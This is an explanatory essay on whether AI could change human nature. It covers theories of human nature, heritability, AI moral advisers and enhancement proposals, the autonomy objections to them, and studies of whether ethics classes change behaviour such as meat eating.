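# Whether AI could change human nature, and how well people can judge their own biases

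## What is human nature, and what would count as changing it?

Human nature means the psychological and behavioural traits that most humans share, such as fear at a sudden noise, the capacity for speech and a tendency to favour one's own group. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such traits must be inherited, universal or fixed, and some deny that the phrase refers to anything real. The disagreement matters in practice because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, some people believe human nature rules out any broadly egalitarian society, and others believe morality forbids tampering with it.

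A sufficiently advanced AI might argue people out of dispositions that have always seemed permanent, which would add a new case to this old dispute. The people it changed would also be judging whether the change was an improvement, so it matters how well they know their own minds, including their biases.

### Essence, lineage or common traits

The oldest account comes from Aristotle and is traditionally summarised as "the human being is a rational animal", though he never used quite that phrase. Read as a claim about essence, this means that reason is what makes something human, so a creature without it would not be human. Aristotle also drew an ethical conclusion from it. The purpose of an eye is to see, so a good eye is one that sees well. Likewise, if the purpose of a human is to exercise reason, a good human life is centred on reasoning.

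On this view, AI could not change human nature. It could change a person's politics, loyalties and temper, but their nature would stay the same as long as they still reasoned. AI could only change how well people live up to that nature. People would exercise their reason if AI gave them arguments to weigh, but if it did the weighing for them, they would become worse at reasoning, though still human.

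The account also implies that non-humans could share the human essence, a consequence Aristotle did not have to face. Aquinas and Kant cared about humans mainly as rational beings, and a rational being need not belong to any particular species. Angels could qualify, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and so could synthetic agents. Anyone who dislikes that result can pick a different essence. The American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics asks in its founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), whether the capacity to love might be more essential than reason, but it is hard to see what would settle the choice.

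David Hull, a philosopher of biology, thought the search for an essence was misguided. Since Darwin, biologists have assigned organisms to species by descent. Ramsey's *Human Nature* illustrates this with a tree onto which someone has grafted several kinds of fruit. Whatever grows on the pear branch is a pear, even if it is small and round. In the same way, people who lack language are human because their parents were. Evolution also requires variation, so a trait that everyone has today may not be universal later. In *On Human Nature* (1986), Hull concluded that anyone who bases ethics on human nature is relying on "historical happenstance". In Ramsey's summary of the argument, the human species has no essence and natures are essences, so the human species has no nature.

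If Hull is right that there is no human nature, AI cannot change it. People would still have traits, though, and AI might still alter them. But it would no longer make sense to argue that an alteration is wrong because it violates what humans essentially are, or that people cannot help their tribalism because it is human nature.

The philosopher Edouard Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, agrees that species have no essences but denies that a nature has to be an essence. He counts a trait as part of human nature if most humans have it and they have it because of how the species evolved. Some people can lack such a trait without anything being wrong with them, and some animals can share it. Walking on two legs qualifies, but the belief that water is wet does not, even though nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it by touching water. A critic can object that nobody could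 learn it without an evolved sense of touch, so evolution contributes to every common trait. Machery answers that only some traits have their own evolutionary history, as modifications of something older. Human shame, for instance, probably developed from an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and the great apes. Bias against outsiders is one of his examples of a trait that could be part of human nature.

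Machery accepts that human nature might change. He has since suggested that dark skin stopped being part of it about 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin colour began to vary. Suppose AI systems argued most people out of favouring their own groups, and the effect lasted. By Machery's definition, the bias would no longer be part of human nature because it would no longer be common, even though nobody's genes had changed. The fair-mindedness that replaced it would not become part of human nature, because people would have learned it. A critic might say that human nature had only appeared to change, since every new child would still be prone to develop the bias until someone argued them out of it.

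### Five levels at which people can change

"Changing people" is as vague a phrase as "human nature". For example, a manager who keeps hiring applicants from his own home town could change at any of five levels.

1. A belief about a fact. He thinks that people from the next town quit sooner. The staff records show otherwise, and he drops the belief.
2. An attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing. He disliked the company's plan to remove addresses from job applications, and he comes round to it.
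3. A value, which is a general standard for judging what is good or worth doing across many situations. He used to think that decent people look after their own first. Now he thinks strangers have an equal claim, and he applies this to charity and taxes as well as to hiring.
4. A disposition, which is a stable tendency to feel, judge or act in a certain way when a certain kind of situation arises. Two equally good candidates sit in front of him and he no longer warms to the one from home. To count, this has to hold on a busy afternoon a year later, with nobody checking.
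5. Inherited species-wide psychology. Here the manager himself drops out of the picture. Suppose that children everywhere grow up ready to divide people into "us" and "them". A change at this level would mean that later generations grew up without that readiness, even if no AI had ever argued with them.

Change at one level need not carry over to another. The manager can sincerely adopt the value of fairness and still warm to the candidate from home. The cause of this favouritism is also uncertain. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, reviewed experiments in which people divide money or decide whether to cooperate. They judged it unclear how far people favour their own group because they care more about its members, and how far because they expect those members to behave better. If expectations drive the favouritism, correcting a false belief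 could reduce it, but if caring drives it, the manager can learn every relevant fact and still hire the same way.

Dispositions and inherited psychology are the easiest pair to confuse, and a large experiment shows why. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) describes how 1,850 people were sorted into groups by a colour-identification task, so membership meant almost nothing. Each participant competed against a member of the other group for a bonus, then made 80 decisions about points for themselves and another player. In 58 of these, the participant could either take the most for themselves or give up a little so that the other player gained more. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group. At that ratio, someone who chose generously 20% of the time with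 outsiders would do so about 53% of the time with members of their own group.

The favouritism appeared in every country, but its size varied a lot. It was larger where governments were less effective, as the researchers had predicted. It was also larger in more religious and more individualist countries, where they had predicted the opposite, which gives some reason to doubt simple explanations of which societies show more of it. The more generous participants also discriminated more between the groups, so an AI that made people kinder overall would not necessarily make them fairer.

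Favouritism towards one's own group appeared in all twenty countries, which is some evidence that it is inherited. But people in all twenty grow up with families, teams and nations, so they could all have learned it. *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* reports that children aged three to seven already give more to their own group, so late learning is an unlikely source, but early learning remains possible. *The sense of belonging reduces ingroup favoritism in children* describes the tendency as deeply rooted in evolutionary history, and its main finding is that the tendency weakens when children feel they belong. Together, this evidence most naturally suggests that people widely share a readiness to favour their own group, and that how strongly they show it depends on circumstances. If so, AI could weaken favouritism in every living adult without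 changing the inherited readiness.

### Why a heritable trait need not be fixed

People often infer that a trait with a genetic basis must be beyond the reach of argument or upbringing. The inference usually rests on a misunderstanding of heritability, which is a ratio:

heritability = V_G / V_P

V_P is the total variation in a trait within a population, and V_G is the part of that variation that comes from genetic differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives a worked example using twins. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA and fraternal twins about half, so researchers subtract the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins and double the result. If the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.95 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, the heritability estimate is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. Genetic differences then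 account for 80% of the variation in height in that population, under the conditions in which it lives, but this does not mean that genes supply 80% of any one person's height.

Heritability can change completely when conditions change. People with phenylketonuria inherit a faulty gene for the enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, an amino acid in ordinary food. Without treatment, the disorder can cause severe intellectual disability within a year. Once doctors could prevent the damage with a special diet, the disorder went from 100% heritable to 0%, according to *From observational to dynamic genetics*, although the gene had not changed. *Genetics and educational attainment* gives another example: in a population where eyesight is close to 100% heritable and few children own glasses, handing out glasses would still do a great deal of good. IQ scores, which are substantially heritable on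 the standard estimates, rose by 18 points in the United States between 1947 and 2002. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* notes that genetic change cannot explain a shift of that size. The standard estimates may also be too high, since allowing for the culture that parents pass on alongside their genes lowers them from 0.5–0.8 to 0.29–0.42.

Heritability also doesn't capture what people have in common, which is what accounts of human nature are about. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* points out that genes build five fingers on nearly every human hand, yet much of the variation in finger number comes from accidents with tools and machines. Genes could likewise help build a readiness to favour one's own group in almost everybody, while genetic differences explain little about who shows more of it. Low heritability would not show that this readiness was merely cultural, nor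 would high heritability show that it could not be changed.

Diets and glasses work, but neither is an argument, so they don't show that argument can shift an inherited tendency. Geneticists count any influence that doesn't change the DNA sequence as environmental, including schooling and therapy, so a conversation with an AI counts too. Only experiments can show whether it is a strong influence.

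### Bias, persuasion and manipulation

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a standard of accuracy or rationality. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die. The two statements describe the same risk, so a preference that changes with the wording is inconsistent.

Favouring one's own group is a cognitive bias only when it involves a mistake of fact or logic. The manager has such a bias if he misremembers the staff records in a way that flatters his home town. But he may remember them perfectly and simply want his own people to get the jobs. An AI that only corrected errors would then have nothing to correct, and anyone who objected to his preference would have to do so on moral grounds.

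Persuasion changes someone's mind by offering reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation does it by deception or other means that bypass their assessment of reasons. Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish the two. Most of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each has trouble classifying some ordinary cases. A teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet works on the feelings and may add no new information, but it is far from obvious that it manipulates anyone.

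The surgeon's choice between two true figures is also a hard case. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate because it will get the patient to agree has not lied, but is relying on a bias instead of giving a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that having to put it one way or the other does not justify this. It gives the example of a passenger on a crowded train, who cannot avoid bumping into people but is not entitled to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

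An AI could treat the manager much as the surgeon treats the patient, by showing him only the staff records that favour the next town. The records would all be genuine, and he could inspect and reject any of them, but he could not check how the AI had chosen them.

### The argument between Cowen and Balwit and Janack

The economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, of the AI company Anthropic, have argued that AI will change what it is to be human. In November 2026 the philosopher Marianne Janack replied that rethinking our values is part of human nature. If Janack is right, the fact that people revise their values because of AI would not show that their nature has changed.

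The answer depends largely on the definition of human nature. If human nature is reason, Janack has the stronger argument, since rethinking one's values is a use of reason. Ramsey's account also supports Janack. He proposes that human nature consists of reliable causal links in human lives, such as the link between suffering abuse as a child and behaving aggressively towards one's own children. Another such link could be that people who meet a strong challenge to their values sometimes revise them, and an AI that prompted such a revision would be relying on human nature.

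Other definitions of human nature favour Cowen and Balwit. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz equate the nature that explains what people are like with the whole system in which humans develop, including their surroundings. On that definition, AI in the nursery and the classroom changes the system, so Cowen and Balwit are almost automatically right. Their claim is also easier to support if "what it is to be human" means what it is like to live a human life, which is how someone living that life, rather than a biologist, would put the question.

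Both sides can be right under Machery's definition. The capacity to rethink values may be common and evolved, and may remain unchanged, while a particular trait, such as favouring one's own group, becomes too rare to count as part of human nature. Hull holds that there is no human nature, so the two sides can only discuss which traits people happen to have and how those might change.

Some of the disagreement remains however we define human nature. AI may change people's dispositions or only their opinions and professed values, and the change may last or fade. Janack's reply addresses neither question. It also does not show that the outcome would be good, because people can rethink their values badly, and a skilled manipulator can get them to do so. Machery's account of human nature cannot be used to judge the outcome, since it sets no standard for how anyone should be. Aristotle's does set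 one, but only the rethinking that people do by reasoning meets it.

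## How could an AI argue people into a different nature?

Several philosophers have defended parts of the idea that AI could reason people out of harmful dispositions, but no single philosopher seems to have defended all of it. The five premises below are a reconstruction from their work.

1. Some dispositions that most people share do great harm.
2. There are good reasons to give them up.
3. Advanced AI could find those reasons, and convey them, better than people can.
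4. People who grasp the reasons can change their dispositions as well as their opinions.
5. The change could spread to most people and last.

If all five premises are true, AI could make a harmful disposition rare by argument alone, which would count as changing human nature in Machery's sense. But the argument fails if any premise is false, so someone who thinks each one is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think there is only about a 33% chance that all five are true (0.8⁵).

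The first premise would be false if the harm came mainly from something else, such as scarcity or bad institutions, or if the dispositions did more good than harm. Favouring one's own children, for example, deprives other people of jobs, but it also gets children raised.

The second premise would be false if people had no good reason to give up a harmful disposition. For example, a country that trusted its rivals while they stayed suspicious might be worse off, even if every country would gain from a world without suspicion. The premise would also be false if values rested on feelings that no reason could support or undermine.

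AI might have nothing to add to the existing arguments, which would make the third premise false. People have known the arguments against nepotism for centuries, so it can hardly persist because they haven't heard them. AI would have to find better arguments, or present the old ones in a way that persuaded people whom nobody had persuaded before.

The fourth premise would be false if people agreed with the arguments and carried on as before. The fifth would be false if the effect faded, if people chose AI systems that told them what they already thought, or if each new generation grew up with the old disposition and nobody argued against it.

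### Machines as moral guides

In *Living with artificial intelligence* (2018), the Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold arrived at something like the third premise by thinking about safety. They start from the common view that powerful AI must have goals that match human values. But humans live up to those values rather badly, since they easily ignore the suffering of strangers and sometimes contribute to it. A superintelligent machine that behaved no better would be dangerous, so Price and Vold want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". They suggest that such machines would be better than people at finding routes to a better world, if there are any.

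They see two problems. The "getting started" problem is that people must tell the machines what to look for, but people are confused about their own ideals, and communities disagree. Tribalism makes this worse. If a tribe taught its AI that some suffering does not matter, outsiders would have reason to fear the machine, and the tribe could not trust it either.

The "destination" problem is that people might lose their autonomy if the project succeeded. Machines that held to high moral standards might take away the freedom to favour one's own tribe. Price and Vold accept that some losses of this kind are welcome, such as the loss of the freedom to keep slaves or to put children to work in factories. But they doubt that anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo" whose fences are too good to notice.

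An AI could restrict what people do without arguing them into a different nature, just as a fence can stop a lion from eating visitors without changing the lion. Price and Vold imagine an AI that allocates a health service's resources and takes some discretion away from senior doctors. The patients might get fairer treatment while the doctors stayed as partial as before. So even if Price and Vold are right about what superhuman machines could find, the fourth premise needs separate support.

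They compare the task with the one Bertrand Russell set his listeners in *Man's Peril* (1954), a BBC broadcast about the hydrogen bomb that reached six or seven million people. "We have to learn to think in a new way," Russell said. He meant that people should stop asking how their own side could win a war and ask how to prevent a war that would be disastrous for every side. The broadcast is a good example of the second premise because the reason he gave applied equally to communists and anti-communists.

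Russell compared the great powers to two duellists who both want to back out but cannot admit it without looking cowardly, and he proposed that neutral countries mediate. His plan did not rely on people giving up their loyalties. The world has avoided nuclear war since then, although people are apparently as tribal as before. People can sometimes avoid the harm a trait could cause without losing the trait.

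### What three AI advisers would tell an employer

Suppose Marta owns a building firm and wants to make her nephew a site manager. A stranger with much better qualifications has also applied. Philosophers have proposed several kinds of AI system that could advise her, each in a very different way.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, Michał Klincewicz (2016) proposes a machine that would argue with its users. If an employer wanted to hire her nephew as site manager over a more competent stranger, the machine would tell her to hire the stranger. If she ignored it, it would generate arguments from moral theories, such as Kant's, utilitarianism or John Rawls's theory of justice. A Kantian argument might be that she could not want every employer to hire this way, because other firms would then turn away her own children. A utilitarian one might be that a less competent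 site manager would lead to more accidents. Following Rawls, the machine might ask which hiring rule she would choose if she did not know whether she would be the nephew or the stranger.

Klincewicz's example is John, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it, because his parents and neighbours brought him up to be racist. An adviser that only reminded John of his values would not help, because he could sincerely say that he cares about fairness but that Chinese people do not count. Arguments from moral theory would at least show him the contradiction. Klincewicz concedes that John would probably keep his racist beliefs anyway, but thinks John might listen to a machine when he would not listen to a person.

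That hope depends on people's trust in automated systems. Klincewicz says this trust is sometimes undeserved and thinks a designer could exploit it. If John changes his mind because a computer told him to, he has not weighed the reasons, and a computer giving racist advice could have changed his mind just as easily. The choice of moral theory is also a problem, because utilitarianism might favour Marta's nephew if he were desperate for work and the stranger had three other offers. Klincewicz suggests that the machine could argue from whichever theory is closest to the user's own, but a machine that does this seems designed to persuade the user rather than to offer moral guidance. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) similarly objects to treating AI as an oracle, because people are still working out many of the answers it would need.

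Something close to Klincewicz's machine now exists. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues found that chatbots arguing from rule-based or utilitarian principles shifted users' moral judgments for at least two weeks.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose an AI adviser that would let Marta set the standards. It would ask what she values, collect the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they fit those values. They modelled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. But their adviser would be impartial "unless specifically instructed" otherwise, so Marta could instruct it to put family first.

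An earlier proposal by Savulescu and Maslen, which Klincewicz describes, shows how the calculation might go. The user gives each value a weight between 0 and 1. The system scores each option on each value, from −1 if the option completely compromises the value to 1 if it fully upholds it. Suppose Marta gives fairness a weight of 0.8 and family 0.5, and the system multiplies and adds:

- Hire the nephew: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.3
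- Hire the stranger: 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.3

The system recommends the stranger. If Marta swaps the two weights, the totals swap too, and it recommends the nephew. Savulescu and Maslen would also let the system adjust the weights to match what the user does, so if Marta kept hiring relatives, it would learn to recommend them.

Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of moral experts build some basic filters into the adviser, for instance against advice to kill or steal, so that it doesn't serve just any values. Such filters would be unlikely to stop a job going to a nephew. They also expect the adviser to change people indirectly, by giving answers that surprise them. A utilitarian might hear that she ought to give most of her income to charity, and then have to decide whether to give more, settle for giving a third, or stop being a utilitarian. Likewise, Marta might discover that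 her commitment to fairness rules out giving her nephew the job. She could then become less partial, or she could equally well decide that she cares less about fairness than she thought.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers want the machine to behave like Socrates, asking questions and leaving the answers to the user. It would start without a list of values from either the designer or the user. It would check whether the facts support what Marta says, her words are clear and her beliefs are consistent, and it might warn her that she is too tired to decide well. If she said that relatives are more loyal, it could ask what she means by loyalty and whether the relatives she has hired really stayed longer. If she had once complained about a mayor who gave a contract to his brother, it could ask how her own case differs. She would then make the decision herself, and she might still choose the nephew.

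Lara and Deckers object that the adviser which applies the user's own standards does too much of the thinking. If it broke down, Marta might be no better at judging the next case than she was before she bought it. But their own design, which asks questions, is less neutral than it looks, because questions can steer people too. If it asked Marta about the mayor's brother and never about what she owes her sister, it would influence her judgment even if it never stated a view.

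Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, tested similar roles on five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played four characters in six moral dilemmas, with a researcher playing the user from a script. Coders rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities. The Socratic character had the highest average, 5.95. A "rational counselor", which reasoned from utilitarian and Kantian principles much as Klincewicz's machine would, had the lowest, 4.02. But one of the six qualities was neutrality about values, so a character that took sides was bound to lose marks. A "virtue exemplar", which mixed questions, sympathy and analysis, came first once the researchers penalised uneven scores. The study shows that current models can play these parts, but it had no real users and so did not test whether any of the characters makes people better.

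Marta might also be free to choose among the three. *AI as IA* (2025) raises the possibility that people will consult several AI advisers with different goals, much as they now consult different human experts. If so, many of the people who would gain most from an argument would pick a machine that never gave them one, so the change would not spread as the fifth premise requires.

### The case for changing people's biology

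Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson also support a more drastic proposal, moral enhancement, which means deliberately improving people's moral judgment, motives or conduct. They think it may require drugs or genetic changes as well as teaching.

Savulescu and Persson's argument, summarised in *Unfit for the future* (2012), begins with evolution. For most of their history, humans lived in groups of no more than about 150 and had only primitive tools. They came to care mostly about the near future and the people close to them, and to feel responsible mainly for harm they had caused individually. Those tendencies worked well enough in small groups but work badly when billions of people each add an imperceptible amount to climate change, or when a few could start a nuclear war. Technology also increases the power to harm more than the power to help. Any driver could kill several people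 today by ploughing into a crowd, but most drivers will never have the chance to save that many at once.

Savulescu and Persson do not expect democracy to solve the problem. Some people trust large electorates because of the jury theorem, but a slight shared bias can reverse its result. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 49%, the majority will be wrong about as often. Real voters influence one another, so the true figures would be less extreme, and the example doesn't show that voters are biased in this way on any given issue. But it supports the first premise by showing how a slight bias could do great harm if nearly everyone had it.

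Persson and Savulescu agree with the first two premises, but they doubt that argument is enough. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out* (2012), they distinguish between improving moral doctrines and improving how people act and react. Doctrines have improved, in that most people now accept that race and sex are morally irrelevant. Conduct has lagged behind, and the massacres in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s show how quickly people can revert. Despite some 2,500 years of great moral teachers, moral progress has been modest compared with technological progress. People can learn to use a new machine fairly quickly, but every generation needs its own long moral training.

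This last point is a serious problem for the fifth premise. AI might get around it, since a machine that can argue with adults can presumably also teach children, and do so without tiring. But the change would then last only as long as the teaching continued, and whoever controlled the machine could alter the lessons.

The biomedical alternative also has problems. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they believe have a biological basis. One piece of evidence is a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Identical twins tended to make and accept similar offers, while fraternal twins did not. This suggests that genes influence how people play, but it doesn't show that drugs would work better than conversation.

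Nobody has found the right drug either. *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) discusses oxytocin, a hormone that people can take as a nasal spray and that seems to increase trust and generosity. In experiments, people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race to save a group than to sacrifice someone of their own race. It may therefore strengthen sympathy only for one's own group, which would make Marta's nepotism worse. *Moral enhancement wont work* (2014), a critical essay from the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, quotes Persson and Savulescu's admission that nobody has found a biomedical method with sufficiently precise effects, and that perhaps nobody will. They call their proposal cautious and claim only that the danger is great enough to justify looking for one.

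Because of results like the one on oxytocin, Persson and Savulescu conclude that biomedical methods and moral reasoning must work together. People would use reasoning to work out who deserves their sympathy, and the drug would increase that sympathy. Their position is therefore closer to the AI proposal than it first appears.

Persson and Savulescu explain how reason and sympathy work together in a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who credits much of the historical decline in violence to better reasoning. They answer that if you had only reason and self-interest, you could conclude that you should rob an injured stranger in the wilderness. But if you already feel sympathy for one group, and you realise by reasoning that another group does not differ in any way that matters, your sympathy can spread. If they are right, the fourth premise is more plausible for some people than for others.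 Marta cares about her nephew's prospects, so an argument could extend that concern to the stranger. A psychopath feels no such concern, and according to Persson and Savulescu, attempts to produce it by reasoning or cognitive therapy have failed.

### Would it violate people's autonomy?

Even if AI could argue people out of a disposition, it might be wrong to use it that way. Klincewicz considers this objection to his own machine, using an example from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts is a minor imposition on them, but a ban on mountain climbing would take away something central to how some people see themselves. Beliefs can be central in the same way. If Marta thinks of herself above all as someone who looks after her family, a machine that talked her out of that belief would interfere with her idea of who she is.

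Klincewicz replies that persuasion, unlike coercion, leaves the decision with people. He adds that people would have chosen to use the machine, and that it cannot treat them with contempt because, like a thermostat, it has no attitudes.

The distinction is sound, but it does not clearly protect his design. He accepts that overwhelming people with information is manipulation, as is stressing some relevant facts while deliberately leaving out others. A machine could do both, and one that exploited misplaced trust would come close to manipulation even if all its arguments were valid. The thermostat comparison leaves out the people who set the thermostat, who may well have attitudes towards John. And consent means little if Marta's bank requires her to use the adviser, or if a school gives it to her children.

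Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, thinks that disregard for autonomy undermines the main biomedical and AI proposals. In his view, AI could improve people more effectively than human teaching only if it strengthened their capacity to reflect and decide for themselves. This is the best answer to the objection, but someone whose capacity to decide has improved may still decide to keep the disposition, so a designer who took Lara's advice could not promise any particular change in human nature.

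The philosopher John Harris objects to biomedical enhancement because he thinks doing right is worthless without the "freedom to fall", meaning the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer with a thought experiment in the style of Harry Frankfurt. In it, a mechanism in your brain would make you choose rightly if you were about to choose wrongly. You think it over and choose rightly on your own, so the mechanism never switches on. You could not have chosen wrongly, yet you seem to deserve as much credit as anyone else.

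Because the mechanism in the thought experiment never intervenes, the experiment shows only that people can deserve credit without being able to do wrong. It does not show that they deserve credit when something else makes them act well. For that case, Persson and Savulescu reply that people who are good by nature did not choose their characters either, and nobody thinks them less free. They also accept that society might sometimes be justified in enhancing children without their consent, since parents already shape children without asking. Harris's objection has less force against an AI that only argues. If Marta hears the arguments, finds no fault in them and hires the stranger, she could have done otherwise.

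### What if Marta agrees and hires her nephew anyway?

Harris fears that people would lose the ability to act badly, but an AI's arguments may instead fail to change what people do. Marta could accept every argument, agree that the stranger should get the job, and still give it to her nephew because she cannot face her sister. Persson and Savulescu define moral enhancement as a stronger disposition to try to do what one thinks right, and by that standard the AI would not have morally enhanced Marta by persuading her.

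Not every moral failure is of this kind. Giubilini and Savulescu distinguish between failing to gather the relevant information, failing to judge by one's own principles, and failing to act on that judgment. Someone who wants to recycle a cup but does not know which bin to use is already motivated, and an adviser could tell her. The adviser could also help people who apply their principles inconsistently. Weakness of will is harder to address, and they note that even low blood sugar can make people more aggressive than they would wish to be.

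Lara and Deckers accept that their Socratic machine could not correct motives directly. They think it might do so indirectly, because people who recognize a strong argument sometimes reconsider their feelings, and virtual reality could make the effects of a choice on distant people more vivid. If Marta spent an hour seeing the stranger's life after a fifth rejection, she might begin to feel what she had only admitted. But much of that change would come from the vividness rather than the argument, and a designer could make the nephew's disappointment just as vivid. We would need experiments and historical evidence to know how often arguments alone change feelings.

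Marta could also use her better judgment to work around her motives. She could ask a colleague to remove the names from the applications and agree in advance to hire whoever scored highest. The stranger would get the job, and so would the next well-qualified stranger. This would prevent much of the harm, but Marta would still wish her nephew had won, and she might go back to hiring her relatives if the colleague left.

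## Has argument ever changed lasting dispositions, or only opinions?

A manager can agree that a stranger deserves a job and still hire her nephew. To find out how many people act against their stated views in this way, researchers can give people a moral argument and then compare what they say with what they do. The best measurements so far are of what students eat.

### What students bought after a class on eating meat

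In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. One week, about half the students read and spent 50 minutes discussing an essay by the philosopher James Rachels, which argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other half read and discussed an essay by Singer on giving to charity. Without telling the students, the researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them, covering 13,642 purchases.

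Before the class, 52% of each group's larger purchases (those of at least $4.99) contained meat. Afterwards the figure was 45% for students who had discussed meat and still 52% for the others. The drop lasted at least several weeks. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would make no detectable difference to purchases. Many students apparently cut back a little, but hardly anyone gave up meat altogether. Among the 38 regular customers who bought the least meat after the class, only two were clearly vegetarians, and one of those had bought no meat before it either.

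Assignment to the discussion groups was only roughly random. In the spring the researchers filled paired groups at the same pace, but in the autumn they had less control over who joined which group. The teaching assistants chose their topics, and all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for one restaurant. In each group, only 10% of those who used the voucher bought something vegetarian, but too few students used one for this to be strong evidence.

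It is also unclear how much of the change came from the argument. After the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. But students' opinions correlated only weakly with their meat purchases (−0.13), accounting for less than 2% of the variation in those purchases. The charity essay, which argues just as directly for a change in conduct, may have backfired, since students who had read it were less likely than the others to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries.

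In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) tried to separate the effect of the argument from that of the film. This time all 730 students read Rachels, but only half saw the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases among students who saw the film and from 30% to 25% among those who did not. It stayed at about 30% in a comparison group of students from outside the courses. So reading and discussion may be enough to change what people buy, but the evidence is thin, because the researchers had receipts for only 57 students who did not see the film and the result barely passed the usual test of statistical significance.

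Some of these students behaved just as Marta did. After the class, some agreed to eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month. Meat was still in 32% of their larger purchases, compared with 47% of everyone else's.

Evidence on how long such changes last is mixed. At Occidental College in California, economics students heard a lecture on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. In the first year's data, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe them, meat fell from about 58% of purchases to 54%, then gradually returned to roughly its old level. But *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (Jalil and colleagues, 2023), which used data on more than 100,000 meals, reports a drop of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Some students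 may also have cut down for their own health, which would not be a moral change.

These classes may also be unusually successful. In *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab pooled 41 randomised studies that measured what people actually ate and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations. This means the typical person who received the treatment would eat less meat than about 53% of people who did not, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. Adding less rigorous studies raised the average to 0.2, which suggests that weak methods exaggerate effects. The exact figure is open to dispute. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both reviewers they commissioned were critical overall. Jan, one of the reviewers, objected to guesswork in the coding of effects and to the exclusion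 of small studies.

### Ethics professors behave like other professors

Ethicists seem to behave about as well as other philosophers, though a career in ethics might be expected to change behaviour much more than one class can. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combined 17 measures of conduct, some observed and some self-reported, ranging from voting and blood donation to slamming doors during conference talks. Ethicists fell short of the relevant norm in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries, although the borrowers may not have been ethicists.

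The gap between opinion and conduct is clearest on eating meat. In a survey of 573 professors, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of those outside philosophy. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the research and again found no general difference in conduct. The exception was vegetarianism, on which ethicists held stricter views and also reported behaving better.

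Schwitzgebel and Rust's results are good evidence against a large general effect, but they don't contradict the cafeteria results. The ethicists' figure for meat was eight points below that of the non-philosophers, with a margin of error from 18 points below to 2 points above. A seven-point effect like the one in the first class would fall within that range. The professors also weren't assigned to ethics at random. Some people may take up the subject because they find it hard to behave well, and might have behaved worse without it.

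Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people mostly do what they think their peers do. A lively class can change a student's idea of what is normal, while an ethicist sees colleagues eating as before. The second meat study gives this some support. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and the share who did ranged from 5% to 79% across groups. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. If peers matter this much, an AI that argues with people one at a time may change their conduct less than a class does, even if its arguments are better.

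### Ten minutes on the doorstep

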